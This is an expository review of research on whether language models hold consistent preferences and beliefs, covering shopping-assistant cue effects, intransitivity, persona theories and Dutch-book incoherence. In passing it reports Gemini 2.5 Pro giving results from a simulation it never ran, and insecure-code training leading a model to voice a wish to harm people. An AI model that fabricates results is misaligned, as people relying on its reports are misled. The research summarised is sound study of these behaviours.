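A seller can add a sentence to a product's description, but usually can't argue with the shopping assistant that reads it. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured the effect of such added sentences in money. They showed models two products with the same price, rating and specifications, added a sentence to one of them, and asked which to recommend. They then raised that product's price in steps until the model recommended it only half the time. The price increase at that point is the sentence's price-equivalent.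 Each product carried the sentence equally often and appeared equally often in each position.

For headphones, the price-equivalents were as follows:

| What the added sentence claims | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A popular choice | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Best-seller, over 10,000 customers | 12.9% | 1.8% | 13.4% |
| Number one best-seller, over 100,000 customers | 21.4% | 8.0% | 15.1% |
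| Recommended by audio experts | 19.8% | 1.6% | 14.0% |
| Only a few left in stock | 1.6% | 0% or less | 0% |
| 9 in 10 buyers keep it (the rival's says 1 in 10 return it) | 22.3% | 7.6% | 0% |

On a $130 item, the first best-seller claim was worth about $17 to GPT-4o. The claim may carry some information, since a product that 10,000 people bought might be better than an otherwise identical one. The effect also depended on what the claim meant. For a coffee machine, a recommendation from audio experts was worth only about 2%, while one from relevant experts was worth about 22%.

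The last row shows the clearest reversal, a framing effect that costs the customer money. Both sentences state the same fact, yet GPT-4o would recommend the first pair of headphones at a price up to 22% higher than the second.

Counting choices only at equal prices would have hidden much of this. GPT-4o chose the product that was running low 95% of the time at equal prices, but a premium of 1.6% was enough to make it switch. It chose the "9 in 10" product only 72% of the time at equal prices, but kept choosing it at much higher premiums. If each sentence added a fixed amount to a product's appeal, the choice rate at equal prices and the premium GPT-4o accepted would rank the sentences in the same order.

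A price-equivalent also depends on how strongly price affects a model's choices. If a sentence adds 2 units of appeal and each percentage point of price subtracts 0.2, the sentence is worth a 10% price difference, but if each point subtracts only 0.05, the same sentence is worth 40%. Price had little effect on Amazon's Nova Micro, which chose the more expensive of two otherwise identical products 44% of the time when the difference was 10%. Its very high price-equivalents therefore don't mean that it is especially easy to persuade.

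The figures are rough because each category had only six pairs of products. Estimates for the first best-seller claim ranged from 10% to more than 26% across pairs. Scarcity had a weak effect, which contrasts with its reputation in research on human shoppers, though Buecheler and colleagues did not test people themselves. Sellers and anyone checking a shopping assistant can't assume that selling cues that work on people will work on a model.

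### Pleasant pictures and risky choices

*When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* (Zheng, 2026) tested cues that, unlike a best-seller claim, had nothing to do with the options. Eight GPT models chose between a bond that always paid $3 and a stock that won or lost $10. A good stock won 75% of the time and a bad one 25%, and the models had six rounds to work out which kind they had. In each round, a model looked at a picture, described the memories the picture brought to mind, and chose an asset. It then saw the stock's result and estimated the probability that the stock was good. The instructions said the picture was irrelevant.

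The correct probability after k wins in n rounds is

P(good) = 1 ÷ (1 + 3ⁿ⁻²ᵏ)

The probability is 75% after one win in one round and 90% after two wins in two rounds. At probability p, the stock pays 10p − 5 dollars on average, so it beats the bond only when p is above 80%.

The model chose the stock 16.8 percentage points more often with pleasant pictures than with unpleasant ones. Its stated probabilities barely changed and stayed close to the correct values. New information would affect the choice by changing the probabilities. If the picture changed the choice but not the probabilities, it changed how much risk the model would accept at given odds, which is a change of preference. A bank could therefore check such a model's forecasts, find them accurate, and still get advice that depends on whether a customer's photographs are pleasant.

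The models gave their estimates only after choosing and seeing the result, which complicates this reading. When Zheng asked for the probability directly after the picture, the picture shifted the estimates too. The models' beliefs may therefore have seemed unaffected partly because the effect had worn off by the time Zheng asked about them.

The pictures seem to have influenced choices through the models' own words. Even with the same picture, a model was more likely to choose the stock when it had described a happier memory. GPT-5-series models were less affected. The models also chose the stock more often than an agent maximising its average payoff would, in 46% of rounds rather than about 21%.

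### Leading interviewers

An interviewer can also sway what a model says about itself. Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.6 interview its models about 17 aspects of their situation, such as their lack of long-term memory. Some interviewers led the model towards positive answers and others towards negative ones, and Anthropic compared how positively the models then rated their situation. The ratings differed less between the two kinds of interview in later models than in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Mythos Preview was still somewhat swayed, but it usually kept to its main position and objected when the interviewer seemed too biased.

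Steadier answers could come from a more settled disposition or from a memorised script. Opus 4.6 opened 54% of its answers to questions about its circumstances with the same five words, which looks like a script. Mythos Preview's answers were more varied, with at most 8% sharing any five-word sequence. But a model can learn an attitude in training as well as a phrase, and 83% of Mythos Preview's interviews included a warning that its training might have made its reports unreliable. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 5*, the later model of that name describes its own reports as unreliable 97% of the time.

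If a preference is a disposition to choose, it can be stable even if it came from training. Resistance to a leading interviewer is therefore some evidence of a stable disposition, but it can't show that the model's description of itself is true.

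## Random noise or several competing rankings

A model whose preferences look circular may be using several rankings, none of which is circular. Suppose it uses three rankings of the options A, B and C, each a third of the time:

| Ranking in use | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A | B | A |
| B, C, A | B | B | C |
| C, A, B | A | C | C |
| Overall | A, two to one | B, two to one | C, two to one |

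Pooling the answers produces a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, even though each ranking is transitive. The example comes from voting theory. Ramon Llull noticed in the thirteenth century that consistent voters can produce an inconsistent result, and the Marquis de Condorcet formalised the paradox in 1785.

Aviral Chawla, William Thompson and Jean-Gabriel Young argue in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* that a language model may have several competing rankings, like a "parliament of thoughts". It learns from text by millions of people with incompatible values, and then from the feedback of many raters. If the model instead has one ranking and applies it noisily, asking it many times and averaging the answers will reveal that ranking. If it has several, the average may be a ranking that none of its answers follow.

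### What one noisy ranking allows

The two explanations predict different patterns of choice. One noisy ranking is a random utility model, in which each option has a fixed score and new random noise is added at every choice. If the noise is equally large for every option, how often the higher-scoring option wins depends only on the gap between the two scores, and increases with it. When A scores above B and B above C, the gap between A and C is the sum of the two smaller gaps. So A must beat C at least as often as A beats B, and at least as often as B beats C.

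Decision theorists call this condition strong stochastic transitivity:

if P(A over B) ≥ ½ and P(B over C) ≥ ½, then P(A over C) ≥ the larger of the two.

In the Bradley–Terry model, a common version of this kind of chooser, the better option wins 73% of the time when the gap is one point and 88% when it is two. Condorcet's example breaks the condition badly, since A beats B and B beats C 67% of the time but A beats C only 33% of the time. Weak stochastic transitivity requires only that A beat C at least half the time. A chooser that picks A over B and B over C 80% of the time, but A over C only 60% of the time, breaks the strong condition but satisfies the weak one, and we can still rank its options A, B, C.

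The strong condition can also fail when a chooser has a single ranking but is less certain about some options than others. This is why, in the Thurstonian model, a better step on the happiness ladder could beat saving the alligator less often than a worse step did. So a violation of the strong condition rules out a single ranking only if the noise is equal for all options.

### Seven models and four tasks

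Chawla and colleagues tested seven open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters on four tasks. Two tasks had right answers: which of two American cities has more people, and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. The other two called for judgment. Models chose the funnier of two jokes and decided which of two people a runaway car should kill. The car dilemmas came from the Moral Machine, an earlier experiment on human views about self-driving cars. Each task had 50 items, and the models compared every pair repeatedly.

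The researchers ordered the items by average win rate. For every set of three, they measured how far the top item's win rate against the bottom one fell below what strong stochastic transitivity requires. Chance alone produces some shortfall, so they simulated 1,000 sets of answers from the single noisy ranking that best matched the data. The observed shortfall was significantly larger than the simulated one in nearly every case.

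A model might produce the same excess by using a different ranking for each wording or order. The researchers therefore repeated the test within each of the eight combinations of wording and order, and the excess remained in all of them. For the Moral Machine, the typical excess ranged from 2.6 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B to 9.2 for OLMo 3 7B.

Some violations were full cycles, which unequal noise can't explain. GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. An average shortfall doesn't show how many violations were cycles.

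The labels may also have contributed. The researchers named the two items with random letters, but their published procedure draws the letters once for each pair and keeps them for every repetition. A model biased towards the letter B would then favour the same item of a pair in every wording and both orders. Because the letters differ between pairs, this bias could break strong stochastic transitivity even in a model with a single ranking. Chawla and colleagues describe a check for label effects but did not run it.

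### Estimating the number of rankings

To find out whether several rankings would explain the answers better, the researchers fitted a mixture model. For each question, the chooser first picks one of its rankings at random and then applies it with some noise:

P(A over B) = Σₖ πₖ [ αₖ ÷ 2 + (1 − αₖ) × σ(θₖ(A) − θₖ(B)) ]

Here πₖ is the share of questions for which the chooser uses ranking k, and θₖ(A) is A's score in that ranking. The function σ turns a gap in scores into a probability, as in the Bradley–Terry model, and αₖ is the chance that the chooser instead picks either option with equal probability.

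The researchers allowed up to five rankings, with starting assumptions that favoured using few. They then calculated an effective number of rankings, exp(−Σ πₖ ln πₖ), which is 1 if a single ranking does all the work and 5 if five rankings share it equally. People's answers to the Moral Machine, for example, split into three rankings with shares of 59%, 26% and 15%, for an effective number of about 2.6. The models' results were as follows, with an asterisk where the fitting procedure converged poorly:

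| Model | Moral Machine | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 3.5* | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8* | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 3.0* |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 1.6* | 3.0 | 4.1 |

Gemma 4 31B has one moral ranking, which protects children and pregnant women and sacrifices executives and criminals. The most common human ranking is similar, while the second protects doctors and executives at the expense of children and pregnant women. The two human rankings may simply belong to different people. Gemma 3 12B's two main rankings are harder to interpret as moral outlooks. One spares pregnant women but sacrifices a child in a pushchair.

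The mixture was usually at least as good as a single ranking at predicting choices between pairs left out of the fit, with the largest gains on the Moral Machine and half-lives, so the extra rankings capture some real pattern in the answers. But DeepSeek-R1's figure of 4.9 rankings is almost at the limit of five, so it shows only that the fit used nearly all the rankings allowed. When the researchers simulated choosers with known rankings, the method was less accurate at recovering five rankings than at recovering fewer.

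The mixture model found only one ranking in Gemma 4 31B's moral choices, yet those choices still violated strong stochastic transitivity in every combination of wording and order. Something other than competing rankings must be causing the violations, such as unequal noise, the letter labels, or a tendency to compare different pairs on different features, like the car buyer who weighs speed, then safety, then looks.

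### Two opinions about Denver

The results for factual questions make it harder to interpret the rankings as systems of values. Denver is the nineteenth-largest city in the United States. Two of DeepSeek-R1's rankings, with a combined share of 41%, put it third, almost level with New York, while its main ranking put it forty-first. Denver was also involved in a disproportionate number of violations. These results presumably reflect DeepSeek-R1's uncertainty about Denver's size rather than competing values.

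Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion and distinguish it from the moral case, where they think the rankings reflect different values. But we can't tell the two apart from the statistics, because confusion and conflicting values both produce several rankings. A single ranking in which Denver's place is unusually uncertain would also produce much the same choices. The researchers compared their mixture only with single rankings in which every item is equally noisy, so they can't say whether a single ranking with unequal noise would have predicted the answers equally well.

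They also claim only that models choose as if from several rankings, not that the network contains separate mechanisms for them. They suggest looking for independent evidence in the models' written reasoning and internal activity.

### Moral choices that fit no mixture

Wasson and colleagues tested both explanations on their five models' judgments of which of two wrongs was worse. The data form 60 choice sets. Each set contains one model's 21 comparisons among the seven kinds of wrong, at one level of severity and in one order.

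A single ranking fitted 36 of the 60 sets in the weak sense that the model favoured the higher-ranked wrong at least half the time in every pair. Chance would produce far fewer, since only 0.24% of all possible patterns of 21 choices are transitive. But the model favoured the higher-ranked wrong at least 90% of the time in every pair in only eight sets, six of which came from GPT-5.2.

Only 13 sets fitted any mixture of rankings. A mixture must satisfy conditions such as

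P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

If a model that mixes several rankings always picks A over B and B over C, every ranking it uses must put A above C, so it must always pick A over C. Picking A over C only half the time could come from one loosely applied ranking but not from a mixture. Condorcet's example just meets the condition, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. There are further conditions for seven options, so the researchers had a computer check whether any weighting of all 5,040 possible orders could reproduce the 21 probabilities.

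This is evidence against competing rankings as an explanation for inconsistency, at least in these models. The mixture model of Chawla and colleagues is a special case of what Wasson and colleagues tested, because a noisy ranking is a mixture of exact ones. No number of extra rankings would fit the other 47 sets exactly. But an exact fit is a demanding standard. Probabilities of 99%, 99% and 97% fail it, and the count of 13 excludes near misses like this along with large failures. The two groups also tested different models, and those in the moral study answered without reasoning first.

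The models looked much more orderly when Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets. Four of the five models then fitted both a single ranking and a mixture, and all four ranked physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least bad. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the individual sets. Averaging creates a cycle in Condorcet's example, but here it hid inconsistencies. Many of these came from the order of the options. Swapping the options changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 comparisons.

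In an earlier study, some of the same researchers found that a mixture of rankings usually described models' choices best. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, gave simple gambles to ten Llama 2 and Llama 3 models. They found substantial evidence against a transitive model in only 11 of 600 tests, all involving versions trained for chat or instructions. But they pooled answers from both orders of presentation, so a model that always picked the first gamble would look evenly split. Even splits easily satisfy the mixture condition, since ½ + ½ − ½ is only ½. Some of the models that fitted a mixture may therefore have had hardly any preference between the gambles.

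### Answers that swing between runs

Models can also change their answers when nothing in the prompt changes. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 the same questions five times at a low temperature, which should keep answers steady. Both models were highly consistent on mathematics, but they gave inconsistent answers to more than half of the questions that asked them to predict the emoji that went with a tweet.

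The researchers call this "swing". They also found that the answers kept returning to a favourite, even when it was wrong, which they call "rigidity". In a much larger survey of values, they found that the situation in the prompt and whether a model reasoned before answering together explained about 60% of the variation in the values that models expressed. Zhang and colleagues conclude that swing is not random noise.

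That conclusion doesn't follow for repeated runs. A change of situation can explain why a model answers two prompts differently, as in the experiments on news articles and vlogs, but five runs of one prompt share the same situation and trained network, so any difference must come from chance in sampling the text. A single ranking with noise would also produce answers that scatter around a stable favourite. The emoji task has a recorded right answer, so the swing there may reflect uncertainty about the answer rather than an unstable preference.

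### Many characters in one model

If a model has several rankings, they may belong to different characters that it has learned to imitate. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) set out the most developed version of this idea in *The Persona Selection Model*. In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text by and about all kinds of people, fictional characters and machines, and so learns to simulate them. Later training selects and refines one character, the Assistant, which users mostly talk to.

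A persona in this sense can behave differently in different settings. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) counts someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends as one persona, provided that their values stay consistent. But the Assistant may combine many speakers' personas and have values that its developers never intended. According to a forum post, *are we aligning the model or just its mask*, human raters contradict one another and themselves, so training gives inconsistent evidence about what the Assistant is like. The model may then draw on a wider range of characters, and different prompts may bring out different ones.

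The shifts between writing tasks fit this account, since a vlog and a school essay suggest different narrators. The low consistency of GLM-4.5's base model also fits, since that model had no training towards a single character. The best evidence for personas comes from what models learn in training. Training a model to write insecure code can lead it to express a desire to harm people, but this doesn't happen if the training prompts explicitly request insecure code. Marks and colleagues explain that someone who sabotages code unasked is probably malicious, while someone who does so on request is just following instructions, so the two kinds of training select different characters.

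Researchers have also found traces of personas in models' internal activity. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) identifies a direction in that activity that separates the Assistant from other characters, and Marks and colleagues report that emotional conversations can move a model away from the Assistant's end. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) argues that a model draws on its characters unequally, with the Assistant having a special place among them. If so, one ranking should dominate in an ordinary session. But DeepSeek-R1's nearly five rankings have almost equal shares, which is hard to reconcile with that.

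### What would count against the persona explanation

Some inconsistencies don't fit any plausible character. When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it reasoned that this was correct but began its answer with "No" before correcting itself. They suggest that the model had contradictory ideas about the Assistant and portrayed it badly, like an actor with inconsistent stage directions. That may be right, but if any odd answer can count as bad acting, the hypothesis predicts little about inconsistency. Order effects raise the same difficulty, because a character with settled values wouldn't rank physical harm differently depending on which act the question mentioned first.

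Preferences that appear when the model isn't speaking as the Assistant would be another kind of counterevidence. In one experiment, a user's message said that a coin toss would decide the next task. Heads meant a probability problem about dice, and tails meant a script for poisoning a city's water supply. Claude Sonnet 4.5, asked to continue the user's message, wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, it favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred, while its base model was usually close to even. The Assistant's preferences may have affected how the model wrote the user's lines, or the preference may belong to the network rather than to any character. Marks and colleagues leave open how much of a model's behaviour its personas explain.

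It is also unclear whether the characters a model plays have separate preferences inside the network. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) trained a formula to predict, from the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B, how much the model liked a task when acting as the Assistant, then applied the formula while the model played other characters. An evil character's preferences were weakly opposed to the Assistant's, with a correlation of −0.15, but the formula's predictions still correlated with the evil character's preferences at 0.24. Pushing the model's activity along the direction the formula used changed the choices of all six characters tested. The characters therefore seem to share some of the network's internal representation of preferences, even though they prefer different things.

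Gilg and colleagues found no sign of a single set of preferences behind all the characters. In a larger Qwen model, the formula didn't transfer at all between the Assistant and a sadistic character created by further training, so characters may share more in some models than in others. But these characters came from explicit instructions or training, so the experiments don't show that a model switches characters by itself when someone repeats a question.

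A model that answers immediately can't switch personas before it answers, because an identical prompt produces the same probabilities each time and chance enters only when the model picks its first token. A mixture of personas could still shape those probabilities. *R²A* (2026) describes a model's behaviour as a weighted combination of personas, and notes that the formula doesn't require a separate module for choosing among them. A model that reasons first has more opportunity to switch, since its opening words could commit it to one persona for the rest of the answer.

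Asking several questions in one session would test this more directly. In Condorcet's example, a model that picks one ranking at the start of each session and keeps to it will never give circular answers within a session, while a model that makes each of the three choices independently, with the same two-to-one odds, will do so a third of the time (8/27 + 1/27). A model might also stay consistent just because it can see its earlier answers, so experimenters would need to check whether it cites the same values throughout a session and different values in other sessions.

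## Whether incoherent models can be exploited, and whether training removes the fault

If a model's answers contradict one another, someone who bets or trades against them may be able to make a sure profit, and the size of that profit measures how incoherent the answers are. When the answers are probabilities, a set of bets that guarantees such a profit is called a Dutch book. Each bet is fair by the model's stated probabilities, but together they lose the model money whatever happens. Bruno de Finetti proved that a Dutch book exists exactly when no probability distribution fits the stated numbers.

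### The sure profit in a set of forecasts

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models about the next day's return on a stock. For each of 100 combinations of stock and date, they gave the models the previous 60 daily returns but not the company's name. They divided the possible returns into four ranges: a fall of more than one standard deviation, a smaller fall, a rise of less than one standard deviation, and a larger rise. Combining the ranges gives 14 events, such as a fall of any size, and they asked each question about an event in a new session.

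In one case, the stated probabilities were 0.4000 for a small fall, 0.3833 for a small rise, and 0.8167 for one or the other, although the first two add up to only 0.7833. Suppose each bet pays one unit if its event happens. A bettor buys a third of a bet on each part, for 0.2611 in total, and sells a third of a bet on the whole for 0.2722. If the return lands in either part, the bettor collects a third of a unit and owes a third. If it lands elsewhere, no bet pays. Either way, the bettor keeps the difference, about 0.011 for each unit staked.

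With 14 events there are many possible combinations of bets, so Andrews and Sarkar used a linear program, a standard method for finding the best values of several quantities under linear constraints. It computes

profit = max over b of [ min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ (Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], with Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1

Here pᵢ is the stated probability of event i, and bᵢ is the stake on it, which is negative for a bet against. Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i happens when the return falls in range j, and 0 otherwise. The program finds the stakes with the best worst-case result. That result is also the smallest margin by which the stated probabilities would have to move to become coherent. In the example, raising each part by 0.011 and lowering the whole by 0.011 would make them coherent.

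The average profit ranged from 0.002 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Mistral's forecasts would typically need corrections of up to 20 percentage points. The models differed much less in accuracy, with average squared errors between 0.197 and 0.216, although the more coherent models tended to be more accurate.

This experiment tests beliefs, not preferences, and either can be inconsistent without the other. For example, a model with perfect forecasts could still have circular preferences. No one placed these bets, so the profits measure inconsistency rather than money lost.

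### Coffee, batteries and gut feelings

Andrews and Sarkar looked more closely at GPT-OSS 120B, the most coherent of the 15 models. They added a short note in which the person requesting the forecast mentioned, for example, having drunk coffee that morning or having a phone battery at 70%. Most of these notes increased the guaranteed profit, some about tenfold.

One of the worst notes was "my gut says the probability is around 70%", from someone who admitted to knowing little about forecasting. It is less irrelevant than it looks, because it appeared with every question, including questions about opposite events. Suppose a model gives an event a 40% chance and its opposite 60%, then moves each a tenth of the way towards 70%. The new figures, 43% and 61%, add up to 104%, which allows a sure profit of 0.02 per unit staked, ten times the model's usual average. A model that gave the guess even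 slight weight would become incoherent, because guessing 70% for both an event and its opposite is itself incoherent. This explanation doesn't apply to the notes about the coffee or the battery.

Random variation explains little of the incoherence, since 95% of GPT-OSS 120B's answers were identical in all five repetitions. But asking about all 14 events in one prompt reduced the profit almost to zero, so the model could evidently give coherent answers when the questions appeared together.

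### Testing preferences with shopping baskets

To test preferences in a similar way, economists look for contradictions in how someone spends a budget. Here is an invented shopper with $10 a day:

| Day | Apple | Loaf | Basket bought | Cost of the other day's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $1 | $2 | 2 apples, 4 loaves | $8 |
| Tuesday | $2 | $1 | 4 apples, 2 loaves | $8 |

On each day, the shopper could have bought the other day's basket and had $2 left over, so she seems to prefer the basket she chose that day. No utility function that rises with the amount of food fits both choices.

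The generalised axiom of revealed preference rules out such contradictions, including those that run through a longer chain of baskets. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that a finite set of choices from budgets fits some utility function of this kind if and only if it satisfies the axiom. His efficiency index measures how badly a set of choices fails, based on how far we must shrink the budgets, when judging what the shopper could have afforded, to remove the contradictions. Here we must shrink them to 80% of their original size, so the index is 0.8. A fully consistent shopper scores 1.

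*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023) reported the first prominent test on a language model. GPT-3.5 divided budgets in four areas, including risk and food, and its average index exceeded 0.997 in each, higher than that of people in comparable experiments. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) found similarly high scores for later models. When the models divided 100 points between two accounts, one of which would be chosen at random to pay out, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored 1.000, Qwen 2.5 7B 0.980 and Llama 3.1 8B 0.953. Averages for people in comparable tasks range from 0.881 to 0.980.

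These scores are easier to achieve than they look, because someone who always puts every point into the account with the better exchange rate scores 1, and so does someone who always uses the same account. The models could also see their earlier answers. Because the models only divided points between accounts, the test could not detect a conflict between choosing and pricing. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that results of this kind vary with the prompt, the model version and the subject.

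Studies disagree about whether assigning a model a role makes it less consistent. Wen (2025), in *Economic Rationality under Specialization*, gave OpenAI's o1-mini different roles and reported an average index of 0.916 for a basic agent, 0.298 for an economist and 0.127 for a biotechnology expert. The last figure is hard to believe. The expert satisfied the axiom in 12 of 100 runs, and each of those must score 1, so the other 88 would have to average less than 0.01. To score that low, the model would have to pass up baskets that cost under 1% of its budget and that, judging by its other choices, it preferred to the ones it chose. An error in recording or scoring seems more likely. Wang and colleagues assigned their four models various ages, genders, ethnicities and occupations, with 100 runs for each role, and found no significant effect on the index. Roles did change what the models chose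 in other economic games, so a role may alter preferences without making them inconsistent.

The format of the questions mattered more. The two smaller models became less consistent when Wang and colleagues put all 25 budget questions in one prompt, or when they offered a list of allocations instead of asking for a free answer. By contrast, GPT-OSS 120B's forecasts improved when it saw every question together. Seeing the questions together seems to help only a model that can reconcile them.

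A direct test of a model's preferences would be to try running a money pump on it. Andrews reports that Alina Chadwick, Anson Kahng and Jens Kipper showed in 2025 that people could exploit language models' intransitive rankings in this way, and could also exploit their incoherent probabilities. They also proposed correcting the models' answers afterwards.

### Goldstein's argument that the fault is permanent

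The philosopher Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that no amount of data or computing power will remove this vulnerability. A rational agent chooses the action with the highest expected value, whereas a language model chooses the words most likely to come next. He thinks predicting words can't reliably imitate maximizing expected value.

Suppose that a model's probabilities for the next word reflect uncertainty about which ranking of A, B and C the text will follow:

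| Ranking | Probability | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.4 | A | B | A |
| B, C, A | 0.2 | B | B | C |
| C, A, B | 0.2 | A | C | C |
| C, B, A | 0.2 | B | C | C |
| Most likely answer | | A (0.6) | B (0.6) | C (0.6) |

If the model always gives its most likely answer, its choices form a cycle, and a trader can charge it for each swap. This is Condorcet's voting paradox, with possible continuations of a text in place of voters.

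Probabilities can go wrong in the same way. Suppose A and B can't both happen, and a model's uncertainty is split among three views of their chances. The first view, with probability 0.4, puts A at 30% and B at 40%. The second puts them at 10% and 20%, and the third at 20% and 10%, with probability 0.3 each. The model gives the most likely answer to each question. For A and B alone, those answers are the first view's 30% and 40%. For A or B, the answer is 30%, because the second and third views both give that figure and have a combined probability of 0.6. If the model bets at those prices with $100 at stake on each event, it loses $40 whatever happens. A person with the same uncertainty could average the three views and get 21% for A, 25% for B and 46% for A or B, which are coherent.

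Goldstein assumes that the model's word probabilities for related questions are consistent with one another, and that the model is uncertain enough about the ranking. The second assumption is needed because if any one ranking had a probability above one half, the most likely answers would all follow it and no cycle could arise. A model that samples its answers at random would still occasionally produce a cycle, but so would a person who sometimes answers carelessly.

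The argument is also weaker for models that can reason before they answer. A reasoning model can write out the average of the three views, and 21% is then by far the most likely continuation. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested this kind of calculation in *From Prompts to Posteriors*. They invented classes of protein, told models how likely each experimental result was for each class, and had them update their probabilities after each result. Without reasoning, the models' final probability for the right class was at least 30 percentage points below an ideal reasoner's. With reasoning, recent models matched the correct probabilities almost exactly. Predicting the next word evidently doesn't prevent a model from stating the result of a calculation, although Goldstein could reply that "almost exactly" is still short of ideal.

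In a related argument, Dragonevskiy (2026) traces the fault to what training rewards in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*. Suppose a model is trained on two authors who disagree about a claim and write in different styles. The author who asserts the claim wrote 80% of the formal texts, and the one who denies it wrote 80% of the informal texts. A perfect predictor of these texts gives the claim a probability of 0.8 when asked formally and 0.2 when asked informally. A bettor can buy a bet on the claim at 0.2, sell it at 0.8 and keep 0.6 whether or not the claim is true. More data of the same kind would not help, because the model already predicts the text correctly. The two probabilities contradict each other only if we treat both as the model's view of the claim. This could also explain why a model ranks countries differently in a vlog and an essay.

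### Whether separate sessions belong to one agent

Most of these contradictions arise between sessions. One could reply that separate sessions are not one agent trading with itself, just as two clerks who quote different prices are not one person with circular preferences. Goldstein takes this reply seriously and distinguishes the "agent of the model", which would have to be consistent across all sessions, from the "agent of the context", which exists for only one conversation and can take its earlier answers into account. His argument counts against the first but is compatible with the second.

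Filbry and colleagues compared the two directly. They wrote 30 sets of related forecasting questions. For instance, a film can't be more likely to score at least 95% with critics than to score at least 90%. For almost every combination of model and probability rule, more than half of the sets allowed a Dutch book when each question had its own session. When the questions shared a session, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. These rates include any sure profit, however small, and each model faced only ten sets per rule. But the difference is large, and it is consistent with the near-perfect coherence of GPT-OSS 120B when it saw all 14 events at once.

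The reply is therefore a good answer to the claim that a single conversation must be incoherent, but it doesn't protect whoever pays for the model's decisions. The small business that uses the model to sort its sales leads bears the losses from all its sessions. If one session prices lead B above lead A and another prefers A to B, a broker can use the same trades on the business that Lichtenstein used on her student, and the business loses money whether or not we call the two sessions one agent.

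Consistency within a session may also come from sticking to whatever answer came first. This resembles what philosophers call resolute choice, in which someone with circular preferences avoids a money pump by holding to her earlier decisions, even when she would now prefer something else. Gustafsson thinks this defence runs into problems when spelled out in detail. Also, if the wording of the first question determined a model's first answer, every later answer that fits it will depend on that wording too. Such a model is hard to exploit within a conversation, but it still has no settled preference that a user could predict.

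### How far reasoning helps

*Sparks of Rationality* tested models on the four expected-utility axioms and found that, across model families and sizes, they satisfied the axioms more often when they reasoned first. With reasoning, the small model Qwen3-4B chose between a sure sum and a gamble almost entirely by average payoff, switching sharply where the sure sum equalled the gamble's average payoff. It showed little sign of the usual human aversion to losses, but it strongly preferred gambles with known odds to gambles with unknown odds, even though the experimenters had matched their average payoffs.

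The experimenters also induced emotions, either by describing them in the prompt or by altering the models' internal activity. Both methods made the models slightly less consistent with the axioms, and stronger emotions reduced consistency more, but the effect on the models' choices was much larger. A prompt describing fear made Qwen3-4B refuse nearly every gamble. This shows that a model can be fairly consistent under each of two prompts and still choose very differently under them, even though the refusals could be called obedience to a prompt that asked for fear.

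Reasoning also fails when the calculation is too hard to do in words. In a version of the protein task with no exact solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for a simulation, then reported results from one it hadn't run. Once it could run Python code, it came close to the ideal reasoner. Preference reversals may be harder to remove, because no calculation can determine whether a model should adjust its choices or its prices. In the betting experiment, more reasoning removed most of the avoidable disagreement between choices and prices but left most of the systematic gap.

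### Training against a bettor

Dragonevskiy trained small models to resist Dutch books. During training, a program found the most profitable bets against the model's answers, and the model's score fell in proportion to the profit. The bets exploited two faults: probabilities for a claim and its negation that did not add up to 100%, and different probabilities for the same claim in two question formats.

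In the first experiment, on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the penalty nearly eliminated the negation fault. But in two of the four runs, the model became more consistent at the expense of accuracy. Dragonevskiy found two ways this could happen. A model could answer 50% to everything, or it could give confident answers that agreed with one another but had little to do with the facts. A bettor could not make a sure profit against either kind of model.

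The second experiment also rewarded accurate probabilities for claims with known answers. Without the betting penalty, the probabilities for a claim and its negation typically added up to a total about 56 percentage points away from 100%. With both parts of the training, the gap was 0.3 points. Accuracy on new facts was no worse, at 85% compared with 83%, and eight of ten runs met the standard for stability that Dragonevskiy had set in advance. In a later comparison that separated the two parts, rewarding accuracy alone more than halved the negation fault, but disagreements between formats fell only with the betting penalty. The method was less reliable on a 7-billion-parameter model, which lost its factual accuracy in one run out of four.

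That larger model had shown very little incoherence within a format even before training, partly because it was almost certain of nearly every answer. Someone who gives every claim a probability of either 0% or 100% can easily make the probabilities add up while being wrong about many of the claims. A low Dutch-book profit can therefore result from either overconfidence or good judgment.

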